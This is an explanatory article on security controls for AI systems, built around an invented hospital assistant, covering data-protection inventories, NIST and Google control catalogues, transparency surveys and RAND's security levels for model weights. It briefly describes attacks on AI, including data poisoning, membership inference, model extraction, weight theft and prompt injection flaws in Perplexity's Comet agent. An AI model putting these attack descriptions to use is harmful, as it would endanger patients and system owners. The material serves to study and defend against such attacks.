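# Security controls for AI systems: access control, data integrity checks, protection against inference attacks, and what lists of them show

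## Security measures and the documents that list them

A security inventory is a written list of the measures, known to security staff as controls, that an organisation says protect a system. Organisations draw up these lists for regulators, customers and themselves, and most entries are terse, such as "encryption", "access control" or "staff training". For a system that contains artificial intelligence (AI), the list may also have entries on data integrity and protection against inference attacks, which need more explanation. Most people who ask for such a list want to know whether the system is secure. How much they can learn from it depends on what the organisation means by each entry, which is often unclear.

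### What an AI system has to protect

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors and nurses an assistant program that answers their questions from patient records. The hospital bought the underlying language model from a supplier, which had trained it further on the hospital's old discharge letters before the sale. When a nurse types a question, software searches an indexed copy of the current patient records, picks out passages that look relevant, and gives them to the model along with the question. Engineers call this step retrieval. The assistant can also fetch test results from the laboratory's computer system, and the hospital logs every question and answer.

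There is a good deal here to steal or spoil:

- **Training data**, the material the model learned from. Each discharge letter is about a real patient.
- **Weights**, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run it.
- **The retrieval store**, the indexed copy of the records.
- **Prompts and logs.** A prompt is the text that goes into the model: the hospital's standing instructions, the nurse's question, the retrieved passages. The log keeps all of it, so the log is itself a collection of medical data.
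- **Connected tools**, here the link to the laboratory. Someone who takes over the assistant also gets whatever the laboratory system lets the assistant do.

OWASP's *General controls*, part of a free guide from a non-profit group for software security, lists more assets. These include the model's output, which OWASP advises engineers to distrust whenever they cannot trust the training data or the model, and the developers' documentation, which can help an attacker if someone leaves it unsecured.

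Security specialists sort possible harms by which of three goals they undermine. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to the information can learn it. Integrity means that no accident or unauthorized act has changed the data or the software. Availability means that the system works when people need it. A stranger who reads the hospital's logs breaches confidentiality. Someone who alters a dose in the retrieval store breaches integrity, and the assistant may then give a nurse the wrong dose. The goals can conflict. Strict access controls on patient records protect confidentiality, but they can make the records unavailable to a doctor in an emergency.

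### Technical and organisational measures

European law calls controls "technical and organisational measures". The phrase recurs throughout the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the European Union's main law on personal data. *Article 32 Security of processing* requires "appropriate" measures from the organisation that decides what happens to the data (the controller) and any company that handles the data on its behalf (the processor). Both must weigh the state of the art, the cost, the kind of processing and the risk to people. The article gives only a few examples: encryption, replacing names with codes, keeping systems confidential, intact, available and resilient, and restoring data after an incident. The last item in Advisera's copy of the article, *Security of processing*, is a process for regularly testing whether the measures are effective.

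The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, takes "appropriate" to mean that there is no "one size fits all" solution. Two organisations can therefore list quite different measures and both comply with the law, and a measure's absence from a list does not by itself show a breach.

Technical measures work through equipment or software, while organisational measures work through people and rules. Handwerkskammer Dortmund's *Technische und organisatorische Maßnahmen zur Wahrung des Datenschutzes* (2020), a handout from a German chamber of crafts, gives examples that apply to any workshop, such as window bars, armoured glass, chip cards with a PIN, and a written scheme of access rights. The written scheme is an organisational measure, and it only provides protection once an administrator sets up the accounts to match it.

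### Where the lists come from

Article 30 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* is one reason so many lists exist. It requires organisations to keep a record of what they do with personal data, including, "where possible", a "general description" of their security measures. They must show the record to the regulator on request but need not publish it. Article 30 does not require the record to include results from the tests of security measures that Article 32 requires.

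Organisations with fewer than 250 staff are exempt from this duty in some cases, but not if they process health data. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted to raise the threshold to 1,000 employees, with exceptions for high-risk processing, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises* (2026). The Council, which represents member states' governments, still had to formally adopt the package containing this change when European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) appeared on 27 November. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, expects the change to alter "barely anything". The duty still applies to public authorities and to organisations that must appoint a data protection officer, unless the processing is low-risk and secondary to their main work. A hospital would very probably still have to keep its record.

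Contracts also list security measures. In a sample German contract between a controller and a processor, *Auftrag zur Datenverarbeitung nach DSGVO* (2018), the processor promises a level of security appropriate to the risk, and an annex gives the details.

German annexes follow a recognisable pattern from the federal data protection act in force before the GDPR. That act listed eight kinds of control, three of which have names that are easy to confuse. In the German text, which Universität Ulm hosts, *Zutrittskontrolle* keeps unauthorised people away from the machines, *Zugangskontrolle* keeps them from using the machines, and *Zugriffskontrolle* restricts legitimate users to the data they have a right to see. For the hospital these would be the locked server room, the login, and the rule that a physiotherapist cannot open psychiatric notes. The English translation at WIPO, the United Nations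 agency for intellectual property, uses "access control" for all three. The manual of Germany's IT security office, in the English copy at IT College's *S 1.5 Data protection*, uses the clearer terms "site access control", "system access control" and "data access control".

The other five kinds cover transmission, input, contractors, availability, and keeping data collected for different purposes separate. "Input control" means being able to find out afterwards who entered, changed or deleted data. Readers who come from AI may mistake it for filtering what users type into a model.

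The eight headings are still used, although the act is no longer in force. The German town of Gerlingen uses them in its GDPR guidance, and the software company Enneo uses them in a six-page list of measures, *Technische und Organisatorische Maßnahmen (TOM)* (August 2026). Under the first heading, on buildings, Enneo explains that it has no offices and instead describes the fence around its hosting provider's data centre. The list contains nothing about models, prompts or training data, and the headings offer no obvious place for a control on model weights.

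Customers also send suppliers questionnaires. An annex to a German health-insurance contract from MEDI Verbund (2011) has sample questions for a contractor, arranged under the same headings. They include whether former employees have lost their access rights and whether written applications for access exist.

AI developers use model cards, which are short standard descriptions of trained models, and datasheets, which describe datasets in the same way. Appel (2025) points out in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* that neither has a section on security, and proposes adding one to model cards. It would cover the risk of attack, the sources and cleaning of the training data, the protection of the model itself, defences against stealing and inference attacks, and the results of security tests. Appel also warns that attackers can read a public model card, and that the people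 who fill it in may lack the information, so entries may end up incomplete or even false. Nonnemann and Kadlecová, in *How to track AI use and meet GDPR obligations effectively*, recommend linking records of AI use to the GDPR records an organisation already has. AI law and control catalogues written for AI also list security measures.

### The hospital's inventory

The invented hospital has a six-line security inventory for its assistant:

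1. Role-based access control for all staff accounts
2. Encryption of patient records and logs
3. Integrity checks on training data and model files
4. Protection against third-party inference
5. Logging of all questions and answers, with regular review
6. Annual data protection training for staff

Lines 1, 3 and 4 belong to three types of control that work differently, or face different attacks, once the system includes a model.

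Access control determines which actions each user or program may take on each resource. An access control matrix lists these permissions in full, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted actions in the cells. A hospital's matrix might have a row for ward nurses, a column for laboratory results, and "read" in the cell where they meet. An AI assistant complicates the matrix because it reads records on behalf of whoever is asking.

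An integrity check tests whether data or a model has changed since a reference point, usually by comparing hashes (short fingerprints calculated from a file) or verifying a signature. It can only detect changes made after that point. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. If the data was poisoned before the hospital took its first hash, it will still pass the check.

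The third family guards against inference attacks, in which someone works out hidden information about the training data, the users or the model from what the system lets an outsider observe. The attacker may need only a valid account and a series of ordinary-looking questions, so encrypting the files (line 2) does not protect against this kind of attack.

### Two meanings of "inference"

Line 4 is the hardest of the six to read, partly because "inference" has two meanings. For engineers, it means running a trained model to produce an output, as happens every time a nurse asks the hospital's assistant something. Protecting inference in this sense would mean protecting the servers that run the model. In privacy research and statistics, inference means deducing a hidden fact from visible ones. Both meanings can occur in one document. Appel writes of attackers who manipulate "training or inference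 data", where inference means running the model, and two paragraphs later of "membership inference", where it means deduction.

The words "third-party" suggest that the hospital has deduction in mind. But deduction of what? The entry could be about any of these:

- **The training data.** Membership inference is an attack that decides whether a given record was in the training data. If the supplier had used letters from an HIV clinic only, knowing that a patient's letter was among them would reveal that the patient attended the clinic.
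- **The users.** Someone who can observe the questions, or only their timing, might work out which doctor is treating which patient, or that a nurse has been looking up their own symptoms.
- **The model.** Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. The party with most to lose here is the supplier.

A control for one of these can be useless for another. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one record can change what a computation reveals. It can protect the patients behind the discharge letters if the supplier applies it during training, but it does not stop a competitor from copying the model's general behaviour. A cap on questions per hour slows the competitor down but gives the nurse no privacy. Even Appel, who wants better documentation, puts stealing and inference attacks under a single entry and lists query limits, analysis of user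 behaviour, user authentication and secure storage as the defences to record.

The "third party" is just as vague. It could be a member of the public, the model's supplier, or another of the supplier's customers. Enneo is more specific than the hospital about whom the control protects. In the part of its list on separating customers' data, the company states that no inferences (*Rückschlüsse*) about the respective customers are possible. This claim is absolute, and Enneo does not explain what makes such inferences impossible.

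### Four claims in one entry

The hospital's six lines are all noun phrases. None has a verb, so none has a tense, and a reader cannot tell whether "role-based access control" is a plan, a fact or a record of the past year. The entry can stand for at least four different claims:

| Claim | What it means for line 1 | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The control is written down | The hospital has a document that gives each role its access rights | The document |
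| It is in place | Today, the software refuses a porter who asks for psychiatric notes | The settings, or a trial with a porter's account |
| It keeps operating | A nurse who changed wards in March lost access to the old ward's records in March | Access changes over the whole period, checked against staff moves |
| It stops a named attacker | A clerk who wants a neighbour's record cannot coax it out of the assistant | An attempt by testers with the clerk's account and skills |

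People who write the forms know about the gap between the top two rows. go-suite's *Technische und organisatorische Maßnahmen i.S.d. § 9 BDSG*, a tick-box template made out for a fictional travel agency, includes a reminder that the measures a user ticks should actually exist. *Dokumentation der getroffenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen*, a form from the German state regulator Datenschutz Sachsen-Anhalt, is for recording the measures an organisation is already taking.

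Real lists mix these claims. Enneo has a rule that the company must block departing employees' access within five working days, which is a written control. The question in the MEDI Verbund annex, whether people who have left have in fact lost their rights, is about whether anyone follows such a rule. A supplier could truthfully produce the rule even if the answer to that question was no. Enneo also writes that it regularly tests whether it can restore its backups, which is a claim about continuing operation. At least once a year, it hires an outside firm for a penetration test, in which testers try to break in. This comes closest to the bottom row of the table, but the list includes neither the results nor a description of the attacker the testers imitated.

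That description matters because no control stops everyone. According to Appel's summary, security researchers characterise an attacker by knowledge, capabilities and goals. The hospital's clerk has a valid login, no technical training and an interest in one patient. Line 1 may stop the clerk but not a criminal group that has already stolen an administrator's password. OWASP makes the related point that some newer regulations, including the EU's AI Act, focus more on outcomes than on a set of controls, so an organisation also needs to show that it has sufficiently reduced the risks.

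Under the old German act, a description of measures also did not count as proof. Some organisations had to include one in a notice to the regulator, but it only had to allow a provisional judgement of whether the measures were adequate, according to the text at Universität Ulm. A customer could be fined up to €50,000 for letting a contractor start work without first making sure that the contractor was complying with its own measures, according to the provisions reproduced by WIPO.

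## Which measures are documented, and how often

The hospital could have copied most of its six lines from a published catalogue. Government agencies, technology companies and industry groups publish catalogues of the controls they think AI systems need, but these contain no information about what any particular organisation has done. Two surveys from 2025 give some evidence on that. One covers companies that develop models, and the other covers AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in other software.

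### What the catalogues contain

NIST, the US standards agency, maintains Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems in general. It is now preparing "overlays" for AI, each a selection of those controls adapted to one kind of system. The planned overlays cover assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

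According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project has a new name because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep their old titles. The overlays seem to be behind schedule. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June. The project page, last updated on 20 October, lists nothing later than the outline.

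That outline covers only predictive AI. Its two example systems are a model that predicts when machinery will need repair and one that screens job applicants' CVs. The hospital's assistant would fall under a later volume. NIST discusses eleven controls in detail, names 48 more as candidates, and warns that the selection is incomplete.

In all eleven detailed entries, NIST keeps the wording of the control and adds notes on what it means for an AI system. "Least privilege", for example, has long meant giving people and programs only the access they need. In the notes, NIST extends it to models and training pipelines, and suggests giving each pipeline, model service and monitoring program its own identity, with access only to specific datasets. An organisation may have had "least privilege" in its inventory for years, and the inventory entry would look the same whether or not the organisation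 had considered how the control applies to AI.

NIST assumes that users of the overlay already have its standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance. That set includes five of the eleven detailed controls. The other six include threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack and how, and preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. In an ordinary office system, exfiltration might mean copying files to an outside server. For a deployed model, NIST also wants to stop people from extracting training data or details of the model through normal use of the application. The hospital may have meant something close to this by "protection against third-party inference".

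Google's *Controls*, part of its Secure AI Framework, starts from a list of AI risks and has 24 entries in six groups. Most entries list the risks they address, such as data poisoning or "model exfiltration". Each entry also lists who can implement it: the creators of a model, the organisations that use it, or both.

| Measure | NIST outline | Google catalogue | Who can implement it, according to Google |
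|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Detailed entry | Yes, for models, data and agents | Creators; users for agents and for any models they store |
| Record of the models, data and code in use | Detailed entry, under configuration | Yes | Creators; users that store models |
| Integrity checks | Candidate | Yes | Creators; users that store models |
| Record of where components came from | Candidate | No separate entry | n/a |
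| Removal of poisoned training data | No separate entry, but monitoring should detect poisoning | Yes | Creators |
| Checks on inputs and outputs | Candidates | Yes | Both |
| Privacy techniques for training data | Candidate (differential privacy) | Yes, with no technique named | Creators |
| Protection of stored data, for example by encryption | Candidate | No separate entry | n/a |
| Monitoring for attacks | Detailed entry | Yes | Both |
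| Testing by simulated attack | Candidate | Yes | Both |

The two catalogues list most of the same measures, including access limits, integrity checks, filters on model inputs and outputs, monitoring, and tests that simulate attacks. Encryption has its own line in the hospital's inventory but no separate entry in Google's catalogue.

The last column matters when reading the hospital's inventory. The supplier trained the model on the discharge letters, so only the supplier could have applied privacy techniques during training or removed poisoned text beforehand. The hospital can check model files for tampering if it stores them. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, this part of line 3 describes the supplier's work. Readers can't tell this from an inventory that doesn't name who carries out each control.

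Other catalogues divide the subject differently. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 with 243 control objectives. HITRUST, a certification body that began in American health care, offers an AI security assessment with up to 44 requirements. The UK government's code of practice of January 2025 has 13 principles, and the European standards body ETSI soon turned it into a technical specification. These totals reflect how finely the compilers split their entries, so an organisation that reports 243 controls is not necessarily better protected than one that reports 24.

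### What the law requires companies to write down

Some laws require organisations to document particular measures, whereas following a catalogue is voluntary. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include certain uses in areas such as hiring and policing. Where appropriate, a provider must have measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality. This is much more specific than the "general description" that the GDPR calls for. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the provider to describe its cybersecurity measures in the system's technical documentation, which it keeps for the authorities and does not have to publish.

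Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The code's security commitments apply to the most capable models. A company that signs must specify which attackers its measures are meant to stop, including outsiders and its own staff, whereas the hospital's inventory does not specify any.

The public may see little of what companies write under these rules. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the Act requires little public disclosure from developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties are due to begin on 2 August 2026.

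California requires more public disclosure under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, although they may redact some details. The law does not cover small suppliers that adapt someone else's model, or hospitals.

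### What developers disclose about protecting weights

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency. Each score is for the company's flagship model as of May 2025, so the results predate SB 53. Two team members scored every answer independently, agreed 89% of the time, and settled the remaining cases by discussion. Companies could then respond, which raised scores by nearly ten points on average.

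The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports on themselves. One that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses. The team wrote reports on six more companies from public material, with help from an AI agent. For each of these six, the agent found information on 8 to 17 indicators that the human researchers had overlooked, and missed information on 4 to 16 that they had found. The team combined the results, but gaps this large suggest that the agent and the researchers may have missed some of the same disclosures. A zero for one of these companies can therefore mean that it published the information but nobody found it.

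One indicator, new in 2025, measures whether the developer discloses its measures against theft or unauthorised release of the weights. Eight of the 13 companies earned the point. Wan and colleagues do not name all eight, but they publish each company's percentage for the category of five indicators that includes this one, and they name the companies that scored on the other four. The eight must therefore be AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney and xAI did not earn the point.

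Anthropic and IBM both score 1 in reports published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which shows that they disclosed something, but their disclosures differ considerably. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which would slow down a thief copying a very large file, and "two-party control", which prevents one person acting alone from getting access. It also lists controls on the software that staff computers may run, monitoring, and audits. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* describes access controls on the supercomputer that trains IBM's models and on the platform that stores them until release. There are no protections after release because IBM gives the weights away.

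A company could earn the point without any protection, because the scoring rule awards it to a developer that discloses "specific steps taken to safeguard the model weights or that none are implemented". Meta releases its weights, and could probably have earned the point by saying so and describing what it does before release. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists the entry as "Not disclosed". Meta's zero is therefore not evidence that its unreleased models are poorly guarded.

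Disclosure on this subject seems to have improved, partly because researchers asked. In an earlier study cited by Wan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues looked at 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would follow certain security practices. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were keeping their promise about model weights. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result in 2025 in part to new disclosures that companies made for the index. The two studies cover different groups of companies, so the figures do not measure a trend precisely.

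All seven companies that had fully signed the EU code of practice earned the theft point, while only one of the other six did. Wan and colleagues believe the code, which appeared midway through the study, had no influence on the transparency they measured. Companies willing to sign such a code may be the ones that already write about security.

The theft indicator moved against the overall trend in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), where the average total score fell from 58 to 41 out of 100 in a year. Some of that fall may come from changes in the scoring, since 55 of the indicators were new and the team had made several of the old ones stricter.

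Developers also name measures more often than they show that the measures work. According to Wan and colleagues, eight of the 13 list the steps they take after a model's main training to make it less harmful, but only three get the point for publishing how well those steps work. One of the three, IBM, reported that it does not test its models before applying the steps, because the untreated model cannot follow instructions well enough for the tests. Stanford CRFM awarded the point for that explanation, so at most two companies published before-and-after results. No company published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat such tests. These steps mostly concern harmful answers, so the findings have little direct bearing on security, but Enneo's list has the same gap, since it names penetration tests without showing their results.

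### What agent companies disclose

The hospital's assistant can fetch laboratory results as well as answer questions, so a survey of agents is more relevant to it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents. The researchers relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, and did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

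Across the whole index, the team found nothing for 227 of 1,350 entries, or 17%. The gaps were much more common in the part on safety, where 135 of 240 entries had no public information. One of the eight safety fields is for known incidents, and a blank there may be good news, so the 135 probably overstates how much companies leave out. The results for individual measures are more informative:

| What Staufer and colleagues found in public | Agents, out of 30 |
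|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard | 25 |
| A reward scheme or other channel for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| An AI safety framework | 15 |
| Sandboxing, which isolates the agent from other systems | 9 |
| Built-in limits on what the agent's tools may do | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads | 7 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

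Compliance standards are documented far more often than any other measure. They include SOC 2 and ISO 27001 for general information security, FedRAMP High for cloud services used by the US government, and ISO/IEC 42001 for the management of AI. Only the last was written for AI. Four of the five agents with no documented standard come from companies incorporated in China, although Staufer and colleagues caution that these companies may comply without saying so publicly.

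A buyer who finds a certificate in a supplier's documents will therefore often find little about the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents and no internal safety results for 25. Companies that sell agents to businesses tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. For these business products, 66% of safety entries were empty, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products.

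Part of the explanation is that customers set up many of the controls. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, where companies build their own agents from templates and decide during set-up whether an agent needs approval before it acts. Approval is the default, but an agent triggered by a change in data can run without it. Seven of the 13 business products have documented options for setting up safeguards but no documented sandboxing. The hospital's supplier could therefore list every available safeguard in its documents without showing which ones the hospital had switched on.

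Documentation can also be missing where researchers have already found weaknesses. In 2025, security researchers reported several prompt injection flaws in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Some let malicious web pages give the agent commands, and others let attackers extract data from services the user had connected. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandboxing, third-party tests or agent-specific safety evaluations for Comet. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, has its own published safety report. It runs on a separate virtual computer with limited network access and asks the user before sensitive steps such as a purchase.

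### Which families are best documented

Access control is the best documented of the three families, though mainly for a company's own staff. Both catalogues have detailed entries on it, and IBM and Anthropic both list it among their measures for protecting weights. Companies publish less about what an agent is allowed to reach once a customer is using it, although an assistant that opens the wrong record is a greater risk to the hospital's patients than theft of the weights. Only eight of the 30 agents had documented built-in limits on their tools.

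Integrity checks appear in both catalogues, but none of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators or the Agent Index's eight safety fields covers them directly. Outsiders also know very little about the data these checks would protect. Eight of the 13 developers that Wan and colleagues studied scored zero on five indicators about their training data: its size, its languages, its subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether anyone could recreate it. Outside researchers therefore cannot search these developers' data for planted material.

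Protection against inference attacks is the least documented. NIST names differential privacy as a candidate control but has not yet explained how to apply it to a model. Google recommends "privacy enhancing technologies" without naming one, and does not mention membership inference. The two surveys do not cover membership inference either. Their closest indicator is on model theft. Its scoring notes include the example "auditing for suspicious queries", which is mainly a defence against model extraction. Appel's proposed security section for model cards would give developers a standard place to record defences against inference attacks.

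The survey results cannot show whether companies lack these protections or just have not described them, because the surveys did not include that question. The surveys cover companies that make models and agents. Neither was designed to find out how many hospitals, banks or schools list a measure like "protection against third-party inference" in their inventories, or what they mean by it.

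## Three views of what such a list shows

People who write, enforce and study lists of security controls disagree about how much these lists show. On the baseline view, a list is a useful minimum that gives buyers and regulators something to check. On the signal view, it mainly makes an organisation look responsible. On the attacker view, a listed control means little until someone names the attacker it should stop and tests it against that attacker.

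### The baseline view

Many people who build AI systems know little about attacks on them. Appel cites an interview study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned, which included data poisoning. Developers who have never heard of data poisoning are unlikely to defend against it. A form with a line for poisoning at least prompts them to consider it, and if they leave the line blank, a manager or customer can see the gap. This is much of the case for Appel's proposal to add a security section to model cards.

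Existing documentation forms are often left incomplete. In a 2022 study by Liang and colleagues, fewer than half of the models had a model card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had a completed section on risks, limitations and biases. Advocates of documentation can argue that without a standard form, nobody could have measured what was missing. Appel, writing about automatically generated documentation, considers a lower-quality document better than none.

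A standard set of questions also makes it possible to compare suppliers. Wan and colleagues could compare what developers disclose about protecting their weights because they scored every company on the same indicator.

Lists can also help managers assign responsibility. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, gives each control in its baseline list for AI an identifier and a reason. Control COP.PIS-2, for example, calls for cameras and access logs at computing facilities, with 90 days of records, so that investigators can trace who came and went. A manager can use the identifier to assign the control to a named employee, and a buyer can use it to ask two suppliers about the same control.

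Regulators also need written requirements. RAND studied how governments enforce security standards in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and identified four elements of a working regime: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. A list supplies only the requirements, but inspectors cannot check compliance or punish a failure until those are written down. For example, because the hospital's inventory includes role-based access control, an inspector can ask to see the roles.

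### The signal view

Burglars tend to avoid a house with an alarm sticker in the window, whether or not it has an alarm, according to research that Angst, Block and colleagues describe in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017). Organisations can benefit similarly from signs of security. Regulators, patients and customers rarely see inside an organisation, and finding out more may be impractical, so they judge the organisation by what it shows them.

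This argument comes from institutional theory, a branch of sociology that studies how social expectations shape organisations. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that laws, professions and public opinion establish certain practices as proper. Whether or not these practices work, an organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, meaning acceptance by the people whose support it needs. Their examples include data processing. Using an accepted technique makes an organisation look modern and responsible, and helps it avoid claims of negligence.

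However, accepted practices can get in the way of daily work. Organisations therefore tend to keep the official structure while staff carry on as before. Managers inspect less, and people rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith". This can happen without anyone lying. Whoever wrote "regular review" of logs in the hospital's inventory may sincerely believe that a colleague reads them.

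Later researchers call this symbolic adoption, which means adopting a practice for appearance without building it into daily work. In substantive adoption, the opposite, the practice becomes part of the organisation's core routines. Angst and colleagues treat these as two ends of a scale. A hospital near the symbolic end might encrypt its wireless network with an outdated method, or buy a security product without training staff to use it, and could still truthfully list the measure. Researchers cannot directly measure where an organisation falls on the scale, which makes the theory hard to test.

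Some recent writing applies the idea to AI. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that regulatory pressure leads organisations to add ethics committees, frameworks and audit procedures without a matching increase in control over their systems. This is a hypothesis rather than a finding. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) has some evidence from developers working on compliance with the EU's AI Act. They said the required technical documentation had "negligible" value to them beyond compliance. For another duty, telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, the teams only wrote down what they already did, which documented a real practice but did not make the system any safer.

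*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from a review of 161 studies. Companies increasingly use guidelines, toolkits and documentation, but their staff often lack the training and organisational support to do the work well. Deng and colleagues want regulators to put "substantive accountability" ahead of "procedural compliance". Of the studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so this research is better evidence of how practitioners see their work than of whether documentation improves security.

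Language models may weaken the signal further. In *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) point out that people sometimes value a text for the human activity that went into it, and that AI can now produce the text without the activity. Their point is about documents in general, and security inventories are a good example. An employee writing the hospital's six lines by hand might have asked the IT department whether each one was true, whereas a chatbot could write them in seconds without anyone checking a single account. Appel's lower-quality document may then be worse than none if readers assume that someone looked into it.

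### The attacker view

RAND has also published the most detailed version of the attacker view. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels for companies that want to protect the weights of their most capable models from theft. RAND's researchers compiled 38 ways to steal weights and, with help from more than 30 experts, estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. As a rule, a defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it addresses. The researchers then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts.

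Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same five classes:

| Level | Attackers | Approximate limit for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money and expertise but more access |
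| 4 | Leading state-backed groups, in standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND says that a system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop most such attempts. For level 5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system can stop them.

Suppose the hospital's supplier writes "weights are encrypted" in its inventory. To meet RAND's encryption requirement at level 1, the supplier must use at least 128-bit encryption when it stores the weights and when it sends them over an untrusted network such as the internet. RAND sets no rule at this level about where the supplier keeps the key, so the key could be in a readable file next to the weights.

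That would fail at level 2, where RAND asks for 256-bit encryption and a secure key management system. The supplier must also keep the weights on servers rather than laptops, and either prevent stray copies or search for them regularly.

Level 3 includes insiders, and encryption does little to stop an employee who has permission to decrypt the file. RAND therefore wants to prevent even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. They must work through restricted software, which needs careful design. A function that returns one weight at a time might look harmless, but an employee could copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. One alternative is to cap how much data can leave the server. At RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, a thief would need about 285 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND recommends a large safety margin, because a compressed or partial copy might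 be enough for a thief.

At level 4, the supplier also has to protect the weights while the model is running. RAND proposes confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the hardware creates and keeps the key, decrypts the weights, and runs only approved code. In mid-2024, RAND did not consider it ready for production on AI chips, and existing versions lacked protection against physical attacks. Level 5 adds an isolated network for all weights not in production use, along with other measures that RAND then thought could not be fully achieved. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of a level 5 standard for AI data centres.

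A supplier at any of these levels could truthfully write the same three words.

The tests also get harder at each level. At level 1, the company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year. Level 2 requires a penetration test by an accredited outside organisation. At level 3, RAND wants an elite, well-funded outside team with employee credentials and access to the system's design and code, and at level 4 it adds deliberate attempts to extract the weights. A buyer learns much more from knowing which of these tests a system has passed than from knowing only that the weights are encrypted.

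RAND also warns that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Strong encryption on the main copy of a model does not help if a thief finds a less protected copy.

The levels are lists of measures, and they rest largely on expert judgement. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND does not offer the levels as a compliance standard. It sees risks in both flexible and fixed frameworks, since an organisation can follow a flexible one and remain insecure, while a fixed one can distract it from its own needs. The levels cover only the theft of weights, so the hospital would need to work out for itself who might want its patient records and how hard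 they would try to get them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. With input from 20 experts, they identify 44 ways to obtain such insights, including hiring former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to explain at a party, and encrypting a researcher's laptop, a level 2 measure, does not prevent that.

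The main defence here is to limit how much any one person knows. At level 2, teams informally share sensitive research only with those who need it. Level 3 has formal compartments, level 4 separates them cryptographically, and at level 5 nobody works across the most sensitive ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each company decide what to protect and from whom. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, so a claim to be "at level 4" is incomplete unless the company says what it is protecting.

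### Where the views part

The three views imply different answers to four questions that evidence can help settle. Few of the authors discuss all four, so some of these answers are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Baseline view | Signal view | Attacker view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do access control, integrity checks and protection against inference attacks do what their names suggest in AI systems? | Mostly, once the entries are specific to AI | In some organisations, while others have little more than the name | More often against weak attackers than strong ones |
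| Do organisations with more listed controls suffer fewer breaches? | Yes | Only where the controls are part of daily work | Not reliably, because one open route is enough |
| Do audits close the gap between list and practice? | Yes, if a regulator or customer acts on the results | Often not, because a certificate is another signal | Only if the testers attack the system as the named attacker would |
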